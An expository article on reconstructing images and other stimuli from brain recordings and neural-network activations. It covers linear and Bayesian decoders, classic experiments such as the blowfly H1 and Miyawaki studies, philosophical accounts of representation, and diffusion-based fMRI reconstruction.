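# Reconstructing stimuli from neural activity, and whether successful decoding shows that a system represents the world

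## What a reconstruction is, and what it is taken to prove

Stimulus reconstruction means recovering a picture, sound or text from the activity it caused in a brain or an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists attempt it with brain scans and electrode recordings, and machine-learning researchers attempt it with the numbers inside their models. When it works, people often conclude that the brain or network *represents* what was reconstructed. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how the reconstruction was produced and on what it means to represent something.

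*Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) describes an early success by Miyawaki and colleagues (2008). People in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner looked at ten-by-ten grids of patches, each patch in one of two states. Such a grid has 2<sup>100</sup> possible configurations, too many to record the brain's response to each, so the researchers recorded responses to 440 random patterns. They fitted a program to predict the contrast of small pieces of the grid from signals in the early visual areas, where the cortex first processes visual input, and added the pieces up into a whole picture. When people then looked at geometric shapes and letters that were not among the 440 patterns, the program reconstructed them, in some cases from a single two-second scan.

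### The terms

The pattern on the screen is the *stimulus*, the input to the system, and the *activity* is the system's measured internal response. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses, or *spikes*, which an electrode can detect one by one. An fMRI scanner instead measures changes in blood oxygenation, which follow neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called *voxels*. A typical voxel is more than two millimeters on each side (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein 2017, *Decoding the Brain*), and its signal is something like a local average over space and time (Kriegeskorte and Douglas 2019, *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*). In an artificial network, the activity consists of *activations*. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, and the result is its activation. Anyone with access to the network can read every activation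 exactly.

The *encoder* is the map from stimulus to activity. The term covers both the system's own processing, from the eye to the cortex or from a network's input to one of its layers, and any model a researcher builds of that processing. A *decoder* is a map that the observer fits or builds from activity back to the stimulus or one of its properties. Kriegeskorte and Douglas caution against treating such a decoder as a model of what the brain does. Brains pass their activity on toward decisions and movements rather than turning it back into the picture, so the program that drew letters from scans need not have a counterpart in the viewer's brain.

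The simplest decoder returns a label, such as "cat" or "dog". *Reconstruction* is decoding that outputs a detailed estimate of the whole stimulus. It is harder because there are vastly more possible outputs and because the decoder has to work on stimuli that were not in its training data, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain in *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018). That difficulty makes success more informative. Two particular photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog, evoke different responses everywhere in the visual system, beginning with the retina, so a decoder that distinguishes them reveals almost nothing about the code. But if a decoder trained on random patterns can reconstruct a letter, it must have captured something more general about how the activity depends on the image.

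One more term does a lot of work later. The *prior* is what the decoder assumes about likely stimuli before any activity comes in. Writing *s* for the stimulus and *r* for the activity, Bayes' rule shows where it enters:

p(*s* | *r*) ∝ p(*r* | *s*) × p(*s*)

The term p(*r* | *s*) is an encoder, which gives the probability of this activity if *s* were the stimulus. Multiplying it by the prior, p(*s*), ranks the candidate stimuli, and a decoder can return the best one. If a researcher restricts the candidates to real photographs, the output will be a convincing photograph even if the activity was pure noise. Kriegeskorte and Douglas conclude that the quality of a reconstruction reflects both the information in the brain region and the information in the prior, and that one cannot separate the two by appearance alone.

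This matters more now than it did in 2008. According to *Neurons++* (2026), recent methods usually map scans into the internal feature spaces of models such as CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, or Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A generator then produces the picture. Because it has learned from an enormous number of images, it will produce a sharp, plausible picture almost regardless of what the scan contained.

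### Four claims, from weak to strong

Even if a reconstruction is accurate and did not come from the prior, someone might use it to support at least four claims.

The weakest is that *the activity carries information about the stimulus*. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, offer a measure of this, which they call sensitivity:

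sensitivity = I(*s*; *r*) / H(*s*) = [H(*s*) − H(*s* | *r*)] / H(*s*)

Here H(*s*) is the entropy of the stimulus, the uncertainty about it before observing the activity, and H(*s* | *r*) is the uncertainty remaining afterwards. The difference between them, I(*s*; *r*), is the mutual information. With four equally likely pictures, H(*s*) is two bits. If the activity reveals only which pair the picture belongs to, one bit of uncertainty remains and the sensitivity is one half. A decoder that beats chance on fresh data shows that the sensitivity is above zero. Its score gives a lower bound on the sensitivity, since a better decoder might extract more information.

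A successful reconstruction shows directly that neural activity carries information about the stimulus, which is an easy condition to meet. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, each step along a causal chain can lose information about the stimulus but can't add any. The retina therefore carries at least as much information about a picture as the cortical areas that receive it through the retina, and the light entering the eye carries at least as much as the retina. If carrying information were enough for representation, the light would represent the scene at least as well as the brain does.

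A stronger claim is that *the information is in a form that a simple readout can use*. Retinal activity differs between any given cat and dog, but the responses to the two kinds of animal are so entangled that a weighted sum cannot separate them. Responses at later stages of visual processing are easier to separate. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call information *explicit* when a downstream neuron could read it out directly, and the usual test is whether a weighted sum can extract it. Explicit information is available to a neuron that receives the right inputs, but there may be no neuron that uses it.

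One can also claim that *relations within the activity mirror relations in the world*. Early visual cortex, for example, is laid out like the retina (retinotopy), so neighboring patches of cortex respond to neighboring parts of the image. A city map similarly preserves which districts adjoin. A list of arbitrary code numbers for the districts does not, even though each number is enough to identify the district you are in.

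The final claim is that *the system uses the activity to deal with that part of the world*. Pohl and colleagues call this property functionality and illustrate it with a person deciding whether to eat an apple. The decision depends on a neural response that tracks the apple's ripeness. Some of this activity also spills over into a second brain area, which plays no part in judging ripeness. A decoder using activity from the second area could estimate how ripe the apple is and even predict whether the person will eat it, yet silencing that area would not change the decision. Because use is a causal matter, the most informative experiments change the activity while keeping the apple the same, then test whether the choice changes.

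These claims attribute more and more to the system, but a later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. For example, a brain might use information that no weighted sum can extract, if the neurons downstream do something more complicated than adding. The apple example also shows a problem that affects all four claims. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red and every unripe one is green, a response to color will look like a response to ripeness, and the experimenter can't tell which it is from decoding accuracy, however high.

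### Why smoke does not represent fire

Smoke in a forest carries information about fire. Philosophers say that it *naturally means* fire because, given the right background conditions, if there is smoke then there was a fire (*Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A forestry service could build a decoder by photographing a few hundred plumes, recording the position and size of the fire under each, and training a program to estimate the fire from the plume. The program might do well on new fires, and its readout might be simple. Relations between fires would also carry over to the plumes, with bigger plumes corresponding to bigger fires.

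Nobody would conclude that the smoke represents the fire, because the smoke is not part of any system that uses it to cope with fire. A deer that smells the smoke and runs may represent the fire, but then the representation is in the deer. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, makes the same point with tree rings. An onlooker can count the rings to learn the tree's age, but nothing in the tree reads them.

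A state can also have effects inside a system without representing anything. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, imagine a row of falling dominoes. The second tile's fall indicates that the first has fallen, and it knocks down the third. But it seems wrong to say that it represents the first tile's fall to the third, because the second tile is enough to explain why the third fell. They infer that a representation must be able to occur when the thing it stands for is absent. The second tile's fall does not meet this condition, whereas the spillover area and the smoke fail to represent because they are not used.

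### The main accounts of representation

Philosophers who give *causal* accounts of representation hold that an internal state is about whatever causes it in the right way. A photograph of one of two identical twins is a picture of Judy, not her sister Trudy, because Judy had the right causal part in producing it. The photograph looks like both twins, so likeness can't determine which one it shows. Dennis Stampe set out a theory of this kind in 1977, and the difficulty since then has been to specify what "in the right way" means. One part of that difficulty, which Jerry Fodor made famous as the *disjunction problem*, is to explain why a state usually triggered by dogs, but sometimes by a fox in poor light, means "dog" and not "dog or fox". Fodor answered that foxes trigger the state only because dogs do, while dogs would trigger it even if foxes did not.

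Fred Dretske's *informational* account starts from the mathematical theory of information. In its strict form, a state indicates that something is the case only if the probability of its being the case, given the state and normal background conditions, is one. A decoder that is right 80 percent of the time falls well short of showing this. Martínez's looser definition, on which one thing indicates another if it raises the other's probability, is much closer to what decoding measures. Indication in either form is not enough for representation on Dretske's view, which from 1986 on was that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating.

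Ruth Millikan explains a representation's content by how the representation serves its user. On her account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes, natural selection or learning has designed a representation's producer and its *consumer* to cooperate. The content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that earlier consumers of its kind did theirs. For example, a frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes it. That mechanism exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, so the signal means that there is food at that spot rather than a small, dark, moving object, even though such objects trigger the signal.

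*Structural* accounts start from the third claim above, that relations inside the system mirror relations outside it. The standard neural example is the map of an animal's surroundings in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and navigation. Similarity alone is not enough for representation, because it is symmetric. A city resembles its map as much as the map resembles the city, but only the map represents. One remedy is to count only the correspondences that the system has the function of exploiting.

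Most of these theorists agree that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Suppose a walker sees a piece of rope on a path and takes it for a snake. The rope caused the walker's mental state, but the state is about a snake, so it is mistaken. If a state meant whatever caused it, this one would mean "snake or rope" and would be correct. Every error would likewise become a correct representation of something vaguer. Smoke also fails this test, because smoke without fire has some other cause and is not an error.

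There is less agreement about what a system needs in order to be capable of error. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya require that the system itself be able to discover its mistake. By their standard, a feedforward network (one that passes signals in a single direction, from input to output) makes no error of its own when it labels a young face with painted wrinkles as "old", because it responded to wrinkles that are there. Under Millikan's weaker standard, the frog's signal is wrong whenever there is no food, even if the frog never finds out.

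Misperception also complicates how researchers score decoders. They normally compare the output with the stimulus that was on the screen, so if a person is shown a rope but sees a snake, the decoder that draws a rope scores best. Kamitani and colleagues instead define image reconstruction as the recovery of images that approximate what the person experiences, which here would be the snake. That target is harder to score because nobody has a copy of the experience to compare with the picture.

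Some philosophers think the search for a definition of representation is unnecessary. Richmond argues in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that talk of representation helps scientists project the structure of one domain onto another. For example, people who study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, describe its pin-and-slot device as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. The description gives them a model of how the gears work, and for that purpose it does not matter whether the device "really" represents the moon. On this view, the word "represents" matters less, but scientists still need evidence for their models, because a model that describes neurons in terms of the picture can be wrong about what those neurons do.

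### The decoder's dictum

Many neuroscientists have moved from decoding to representation with less argument. Ritchie and colleagues use the term *decoder's dictum* for the idea that if an observer can decode information from a system's activity, that is strong evidence of what the activity represents. They find this inference throughout the field. In 2005, for instance, Hung and colleagues decoded the identity of objects from cells in a monkey's temporal cortex about an eighth of a second after each object appeared, and presented their approach as a way to characterize what the area represents.

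The dictum is a claim about evidence, so the smoke example does not refute it by itself. Decodability can be good evidence of representation without being the same thing, as a fever can be good evidence of an infection. The dictum's strength depends on how often brains and networks represent the information that can be decoded from them, and Ritchie and colleagues set out the reasons for expecting that they usually do. A successful decoder shows that the information is there, and if neurons jointly encode something for later use, there must be some way to read it out. On a view like Dretske's, a representation is information in a usable format. If a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum, also resembles what a downstream neuron does with its inputs, then successful linear decoding seems to be evidence that the information is in a format the brain itself can use. Ritchie and colleagues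 reject the dictum because a linear decoder can exploit patterns that the brain ignores. The argument for the dictum also requires a decoder that does little more than weigh and add the measured signals, like the ones that Miyawaki and colleagues fitted to their scans.

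## Fitting a linear map from activity to stimulus

For one property of the stimulus, such as the brightness of a single pixel, a linear decoder's estimate is the weighted sum

ŝ = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*r*<sub>n</sub>

Each *r* is a signal (a firing rate, a voxel's response or a unit's activation) and each *w* is its weight. A researcher can reconstruct a whole image by fitting a separate set of weights for every pixel.

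### Finding the weights

The weights come from examples. The researcher presents many stimuli, records the activity each one causes, and arranges the recordings in a table **R** with one row per presentation and one column per signal. The true values of the property go in a list **s**. *Least squares* then picks the weights that minimize the total squared error, Σ(*s* − ŝ)². If every signal and the stimulus have an average of zero, the solution is

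**w** = (**R**<sup>T</sup>**R**)<sup>−1</sup> **R**<sup>T</sup>**s**

**R**<sup>T</sup>**s** measures how strongly each signal varies with the stimulus. **R**<sup>T</sup>**R** measures how the signals vary with one another, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for these correlations. Without this correction, a decoder would count the same evidence twice when two neurons carried nearly the same signal.

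Least squares runs into trouble when there are more signals than examples, as often happens with fMRI. Many different sets of weights will then fit the examples perfectly, even if the activity is pure noise. The problem starts well before that point. Given two almost identical voxels, least squares may assign them weights of 50 and −49 because the tiny differences between them happened to line up with the stimulus in this sample. *Ridge regression* discourages such solutions by charging for large weights. It minimizes Σ(*s* − ŝ)² + λΣ*w*², which gives

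**w** = (**R**<sup>T</sup>**R** + λ**I**)<sup>−1</sup> **R**<sup>T</sup>**s**

where **I** is the identity matrix and λ sets the price. With only one signal, the formula reduces to *w* = Σ*rs* / (Σ*r*² + λ), so raising λ pulls the weight toward zero. The decoder becomes less sensitive to accidents of the sample, but its estimates also become too timid. Researchers usually choose λ by trying several values on examples that they set aside for the purpose. As Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out, the penalty amounts to assuming in advance that the weights follow a bell curve centered on zero. That is a prior about the decoder, and it is separate from any prior about which stimuli are likely.

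A good fit to the training examples proves very little, so researchers have to test the decoder on data they did not use to fit it. How much a success proves depends on the test data. New recordings of the same pictures are the easiest test, and passing it reveals little, as with the photographs of one cat and one dog. Other pictures of the same kind are a harder test, and pictures of a different kind, such as letters after training on random patterns, are harder still. Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that researchers can generalize their claims only as far as the decoder generalizes.

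### From one fly neuron to a moving scene

An early reconstruction from spikes used one neuron in a blowfly. The neuron, known as H1, responds to horizontal motion across the fly's whole visual field. Bialek, Rieke and colleagues, in *Reading a Neural Code*, showed a fly a random pattern that jumped sideways by an unpredictable amount every half a millisecond, and they recorded the times of H1's spikes. They then looked for a single waveform *F* that would best reproduce the pattern's velocity if they placed a copy of it at every spike and added up the copies:

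ŝ(*t*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *F*(*t* − *t*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *t*<sub>i</sub> is the time of the *i*-th spike. This is the same weighted sum as before, but with a weight for each time lag instead of each neuron. The team fitted *F* by least squares and applied it to a stretch of recording they had held out. Because H1 fires faster for motion in one direction and slower for the other, a fly combines the H1 neurons from both of its eyes. The team recorded only one of them, and used its response to the mirror image of the motion in place of the other's response.

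With a delay of only 10 milliseconds between the motion and the estimate, the decoder recovered essentially nothing, because the eye's receptors take about that long to respond to light. Accuracy improved with longer delays and leveled off at around 40 milliseconds, in which time H1 fires a few spikes at most. A fly chasing another can correct its course in as little as 30 milliseconds, so it too must act on just a few spikes. *Physical principles in neural coding and computation* (Princeton University, 2007), which summarizes the 1991 journal version of the experiment, gives an error of about 0.06 degrees over 30 milliseconds, roughly a twentieth of the spacing between the detectors in the fly's eye.

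Bialek and colleagues also tried adding a term for pairs of spikes, which made a negligible difference. This is surprising because a neuron that either fires or stays silent is far from linear. According to a theoretical explanation cited in the Princeton summary, a linear decoder can work on a strongly nonlinear encoder as long as the neuron fires few spikes in the time the stimulus takes to change. Successfully decoding the stimulus with a weighted sum is therefore not evidence that the neuron itself computes one.

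Stanley, Li and Dan (1999), in *Reconstruction of Natural Scenes from Ensemble Responses in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, extended the method from reconstructing one changing number to reconstructing a moving picture. The lateral geniculate nucleus is the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye to the cortex. The researchers showed anesthetized cats eight 16-second black-and-white movies of streets, rooms and woods, and repeated each movie eight times. They pooled 177 cells from 11 experiments to cover a 32-by-32-pixel patch of the scene. For each pixel, they used the 7 to 20 cells whose *receptive fields*, the regions in which light affects a cell's firing, included that pixel.

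Tree trunks, branches and a human face were visible in the reconstructed movies. The correlation between the true and the reconstructed brightness peaked at 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern. As a control, the researchers paired the responses with the wrong movies, and the real reconstructions did better at every frequency examined.

Stanley and colleagues fitted the filters on 63 of the 64 showings and tested them on the remaining one. The fitting data therefore included seven other showings of the test movie, which made the test less demanding than one on a new movie. Each pixel also had about 1,400 weights (some 14 cells with 99 time lags each), while the eight movies contained only 4,096 different frames. Part of the accuracy may therefore be specific to those movies.

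The number of cells also mattered. Reconstructions of natural scenes improved little beyond 12 to 16 cells per pixel. Reconstructions of white noise, in which every pixel flickers independently, were much poorer and were still improving at 20 cells. Stanley and colleagues attribute the difference to the redundancy of natural scenes. Neighboring pixels tend to be similar, as do successive moments, and filters fitted to natural movies exploit this. In effect, the filters contain an implicit prior.

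### Starting from the encoder

Another way to build a decoder is to model how each cell responds and then work backward. The classic example decodes an action instead of a stimulus, but the mathematics is the same. In *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, Georgopoulos (1986) and two colleagues trained monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others arranged around it in three dimensions. They studied 282 neurons in the motor cortex, and the firing of 224 of them fit a simple rule:

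firing rate = *b* + *k* cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's *preferred direction*, the direction for which it fires fastest. The constants *b* and *k* differ from cell to cell. Because the cosine changes gradually, every cell responds to a wide range of movements, and no single cell can identify a particular movement. To combine the cells, the researchers drew an arrow for each cell along its preferred direction, with a length equal to its firing rate minus *b*. If a cell fired below *b*, its arrow pointed the opposite way. The sum of the arrows, which they called the *population vector*, pointed close to the direction of the reach.

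Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, repeated the analysis with 475 cells. When they used the firing rates predicted by the cosine rule, the population vector missed the true direction by 14.6 degrees on average. With the observed rates, the average miss ranged from 13.1 to 34.1 degrees, depending on how they normalized the cells' activity. In one example the vector pointed the right way 160 milliseconds before the arm moved. A follow-up, *Direct cortical representation of drawing* (1994), showed that a series of such vectors could trace the path of a monkey's hand as it drew spirals.

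The population vector makes no correction for overlap between cells. Suppose a monkey reaches up and to the right at 45 degrees, and one recorded cell prefers right while two prefer up. If *k* is 10 for all three, each fires about 7 spikes per second above its *b*. Their arrows add up to 7 rightward and 14 upward, so the population vector points at 63 degrees. Least squares would avoid the error by splitting the upward weight between the two upward cells. Georgopoulos and colleagues showed that the population vector is exact if the preferred directions are spread evenly through space, the tuning is symmetric around each of them, and *b* and *k* are unrelated to the direction a cell prefers.

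Bayes' rule provides a more general way to invert an encoder. The researcher fits a model of how the signals, including their noise, depend on the stimulus. For each candidate stimulus, the decoder multiplies the probability of the recording given that stimulus by the stimulus's prior probability. Suppose a recording is three times as probable if the picture showed a snake than if it showed a rope, but ropes are ten times as common among the candidates. The odds are then ten to three in favor of the rope, so the decoder returns the rope.

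In the simplest case this procedure gives a linear decoder. Let the response be the stimulus plus noise, with both following bell curves around zero, and write σ<sub>s</sub>² and σ<sub>n</sub>² for their variances. The most probable stimulus is then

ŝ = *r* × σ<sub>s</sub>² / (σ<sub>s</sub>² + σ<sub>n</sub>²)

If the two variances are equal, a response of 4 yields an estimate of 2. As the noise grows, the estimate moves toward the average stimulus, zero. Given enough examples, least squares would find the same weight of one half without anyone specifying the noise or the prior. This is how the cat filters came to reflect the statistics of natural movies. An explicit Bayesian decoder, by contrast, lets a researcher change the prior without refitting the encoder.

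Kamitani and colleagues trace this approach in fMRI to Thirion and colleagues, who in 2006 inverted the map of the visual field in early visual cortex and obtained images that were hard to recognize. In 2008 Kay and colleagues fitted an encoder to each voxel and used it to identify which photograph a person was viewing. They predicted the activity for every candidate photograph and chose the one whose prediction was closest to the measured activity. In 2009 Naselaris and colleagues reconstructed photographs, using a prior that allowed only real photographs as outputs.

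### Building a picture from local pieces

Miyawaki, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Human Brain Activity*, fitted their decoders directly and used no prior about which pictures were likely. The pictures were ten-by-ten grids in which each patch was either a flickering checkerboard or blank. Two people saw 440 random patterns once each, for six seconds, and in a separate session saw five letters and five geometric shapes.

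Each local decoder estimated the contrast of one small rectangle in the grid: a single patch, two patches side by side, two stacked, or a two-by-two square. The rectangles overlapped and covered every possible position, which makes 361 of them. The researchers combined them as

Î(*x*) = Σ<sub>m</sub> λ<sub>m</sub> *C*<sub>m</sub>(*r*) φ<sub>m</sub>(*x*)

Here Î(*x*) is the reconstructed contrast at position *x*, φ<sub>m</sub> marks out rectangle *m*, and *C*<sub>m</sub> is the contrast that the local decoder estimates from the scan. The coefficient λ<sub>m</sub> is the weight given to rectangle *m* and is unrelated to the ridge penalty. The researchers fitted these coefficients to reduce the error on training images. They fitted the local decoders with a sparse method that gives most voxels a weight of exactly zero.

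The reconstructed letters and shapes had an average correlation of 0.68 with the originals for one person and 0.62 for the other. When the screen showed a random pattern, the reconstruction was closer to that pattern than to any other random candidate far more often than chance, even among ten million candidates. Extrapolating from these results, the researchers estimated that for the better participant the decoder would still identify the right pattern more than 10 percent of the time among 10<sup>10.8</sup> candidates. Identifying the pattern doesn't require an accurate value for every patch, because two random patterns typically differ in about half of their hundred patches. The estimate is also far below 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is the number of patterns the decoder could output rather than the number it could tell apart.

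A few hundred examples were enough because the researchers had built the layout of the visual field into the decoder's output. Each patch has only two states, and it appears in each about 220 times across 440 random patterns. Local decoders trained on these examples can then correctly reconstruct combinations they have never encountered, such as letters. A decoder that returned the training pattern with the most similar activity could never produce a letter, because the training patterns were random.

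This depends on the brain as well as the decoder. Because of retinotopy, different patches mainly affect different voxels, and earlier fMRI experiments had found that the response to several patches roughly equals the sum of the responses to each. If a patch's effect on the scan had depended heavily on its neighbors, local decoders fitted to random patterns could have failed on letters. Training on random patterns also helped, because one patch in them gives no information about the next. If the team had trained only on letters, whose strokes are predictable, a decoder could have learned to predict one patch from activity that another patch caused.

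Miyawaki and colleagues fitted the decoders without specifying which voxels corresponded to which patch, yet the largest weights lay near where standard retinotopic mapping located each patch. The choice of rectangles was not essential either. Kamitani and colleagues describe a later method by Fujiwara and colleagues (2013) that learned its image pieces from the same data, and many of them resembled the ones Miyawaki's team had picked by hand. Recent decoders often use a trained network's latent features instead.

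### Why the weights are not a map

In this experiment, the weights looked roughly like a map of where the brain represents each patch, but they also reflected correlations between voxels. The decoders did better than simpler ones that used only the most responsive voxel for each patch, or an average of the responsive voxels. Part of this advantage came from the correlations, since shuffling the training trials to remove them made the decoders worse. Many voxels also had negative weights, often right beside voxels with positive ones, and these negative weights shrank after the shuffling.

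A negative weight can be useful even if the voxel does not respond to the stimulus. For example, if one voxel's response is the stimulus plus some noise and another's is the same noise alone, subtracting the second response from the first recovers the stimulus.

| Stimulus | Noise | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 1 − response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
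| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The first cell's response is 5 for a stimulus of 3 and also for a stimulus of 1, so it doesn't reliably identify the stimulus by itself. Subtracting the second cell's response removes the noise and recovers the stimulus exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The weights are equal in size even though the second cell's response is unrelated to the stimulus and would be useless to a decoder on its own.

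This example comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, where the shared noise might be a heartbeat that two sensors pick up. They also construct a case in which the uninformative channel should get twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer and the other channel has 0.04, but together they reach 0.92. The same thing can happen across time. A decoder may subtract activity recorded just before a picture appears to remove a slow drift, and its weights could then make it seem that the brain had information about the picture in advance.

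Conversely, a voxel that gets no weight may still carry information. If two voxels carry the same information, a sparse method may keep one and discard the other more or less arbitrarily, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas note. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses decoder weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon could remove tissue unrelated to the function in question and miss tissue involved in it.

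They offer a correction for linear decoders. Instead of the weight on a signal, the researcher calculates how that signal varies with the decoder's output:

*a*<sub>i</sub> = Cov(*r*<sub>i</sub>, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

In the two-cell example, ŝ equals the stimulus. The first response rises one for one with it, so *a*<sub>1</sub> is 1, and the second response is independent of it, so *a*<sub>2</sub> is 0. The corrected values show which signals reflect the stimulus, and the original weights show how to extract it. We can't tell from either set whether neurons downstream perform the same subtraction.

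Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest the simpler remedy of interpreting a decoder's accuracy instead of its weights. To find out where information is, a researcher can fit a separate decoder to each region and compare the scores. When Miyawaki and colleagues fitted one decoder to voxels from visual areas V1 to V4 together, nearly all of the nonzero weights fell in V1, which could suggest that the later areas had nothing to contribute. But when they fitted separate decoders to V1, V2 and V3, the reconstructions got progressively worse from one area to the next, with no sharp drop after V1.

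## Reconstructing natural images with learned features and image generators

Fitting weights for every pixel works for a grid of a hundred patches but scales poorly to photographs. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. The things people notice in it, such as a dog, can appear at any position and in any color, so no fixed weighted sum of pixels can identify them. Most recent methods therefore decode a description of the picture and then generate an image from that description.

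Kamitani and colleagues divide these methods into a *translator* and a *generator*. Between them are *latent features*, the numbers by which a trained model describes an image. If *f*(*s*) stands for the features of image *s*, *T* for the translator and *G* for the generator, then

*T*(*r*) ≈ *f*(*s*) and ŝ = *G*(*T*(*r*))

The translator estimates the features from the activity *r*, and the generator produces an image from the estimate. Only *T* needs brain data. Researchers usually download *f* and *G*, which machine-learning groups have already trained on enormous collections of images. This makes the approach practical, since a person can view only a few thousand pictures in a scanner. A reconstruction can be wrong because *T* estimated the features incorrectly, because *f* left something out, or because *G* added something.

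### Searching for an image that fits the decoded features

In *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity* (2019), Shen, Horikawa and colleagues took their features from VGG19, a 19-layer network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its early layers respond to simple things like edges, and its late layers to complex shapes and kinds of object. Horikawa and Kamitani had found in 2017 that fMRI activity predicts such features, with early visual areas predicting the early layers best and later areas the late ones.

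Three people viewed 1,200 photographs five times each. For each person, the researchers fitted one sparse linear decoder for every unit in VGG19, using at most 500 voxels per decoder. The network has nearly 15 million units at the image size used.

The generator in this method is a search. A program starts with an arbitrary image *v*, runs it through VGG19, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce

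Σ<sub>l</sub> β<sub>l</sub> ‖*f*<sub>l</sub>(*v*) − *y*<sub>l</sub>‖²

Here *f*<sub>l</sub>(*v*) is the list of the image's features in layer *l*, and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the list decoded from the scan. The factor β<sub>l</sub> is 1/‖*y*<sub>l</sub>‖², which stops layers with large values from dominating. In a second version, the program adjusted the input of a network trained to produce natural images, instead of adjusting the pixels directly, so the result had to be an image that this network could produce.

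The test photographs came from categories absent from the training set, so this was *zero-shot prediction*. The researchers showed each of the 50 photographs 24 times and averaged the scans. They compared each reconstruction with the true photograph and another test photograph, and counted how often the true one was the closer match. Guessing would score 50 percent. Without the image-producing network, the reconstructions scored 79.7 percent when a computer compared pixels and 96.0 percent when people judged the likeness. With the network, the pixel score fell to 76.1 percent and the human score rose to 97.0 percent.

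Without the image-producing network, the method also reconstructed colored shapes and letters, although VGG19 and the decoders had been fitted only to photographs. Reconstructions of the shapes scored 70.5 percent by pixels and 91.0 percent by human judgment, and those of the letters scored 95.6 and 99.6 percent.

Most of the error came from the translator. When Shen and colleagues gave the search a picture's true VGG19 features, it recovered the picture almost completely. Reconstructions from scans often swapped light and dark. The researchers suspect that fMRI signals contain little information about absolute brightness, because first-layer features for light-dark contrast were much easier to decode when the researchers ignored the sign.

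### Steering a diffusion model

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise that its developers have added to images. To make a new picture, it starts from noise and removes a little at a time, while a caption or another description guides each step. A *latent* diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image, which takes less computation.

Takagi and Nishimoto (2022), in *High-resolution image reconstruction with latent diffusion models from human brain activity*, used Stable Diffusion, a public latent diffusion model, without training or fine-tuning any deep network. They fitted only the maps from brain scans to the model's two inputs, which are a compressed image and a description that guides the noise removal.

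*Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion* (Ozcelik and VanRullen, 2023) introduced a two-stage method called Brain-Diffuser. In the first stage, ridge regression predicts the latent features of an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses images and expands them again. Expanding the predicted features gives a rough picture with approximately the right layout. In the second stage, further ridge regressions predict the features that CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions, would extract from the photograph and its caption. A diffusion model then adds noise to the rough picture and removes the noise, guided by both sets of features.

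| | Deep image reconstruction (2019) | Brain-Diffuser (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to scans | Sparse linear regression | Ridge regression |
| Ready-made features | All 19 layers of VGG19 | Autoencoder features, CLIP image and text features |
| Generator | Search over pixels, with or without a ready-made image network | Ready-made autoencoder, then ready-made diffusion model |

In both cases, the part fitted to brain activity is a set of weighted sums, like the decoders in the previous section. Much of the improvement in how the pictures look between 2019 and 2023 came from better generators.

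### What the choice of features rules out

If two pictures have the same features, a generator working from those features cannot distinguish them, however good the scans are. The caption "a dog on snow" fits a dog on the left or the right, close up or far away. A method that decodes only text-like features can therefore recover the kind of object but not the layout. The generator still has to put the dog somewhere, so the output will have a layout whether or not the scan contained information about it.

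Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, point to PRISM, a recent system that produces high-quality reconstructions by giving an image generator only text. They conclude that the generator may be supplying the spatial structure. Such a contribution is easy to miss because the reconstructions look so complete.

The middle layers of an image-recognition network keep both content and layout. Each unit responds to a particular region of the image. These regions are larger in higher layers, but they overlap, so the pattern across many units can still locate an edge precisely. Kamitani and colleagues describe recovering recognizable pictures from as high as layer 15 of VGG19 with a generator that had never been trained on images.

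Noise in the scans makes these features less useful in practice. Shen and colleagues obtained poor reconstructions from individual higher layers. People preferred images made from more layers, but the pixel comparison favored the lowest layers alone. Brain-Diffuser deals with the same problem by using one set of features for layout and another for content.

Decoding a model's features from brain activity does not show that the brain uses them. If weighted sums of voxels predict *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, then other weighted sums predict *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub>, and this new pair contains the same information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas discuss the corresponding mistake for encoders, the *feature fallacy*. If one set of features predicts activity well, so do many others, and the brain may not use any of them.

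### Reconstructions from brain scans in 2026

Most decoders work only for the person whose scans they were fitted to, because the same picture evokes a different pattern of voxels in each brain. One solution is to align the scans. *Through their eyes* describes converting several people's data into a common form so that a Brain-Diffuser trained on one person could decode the others' scans without modification.

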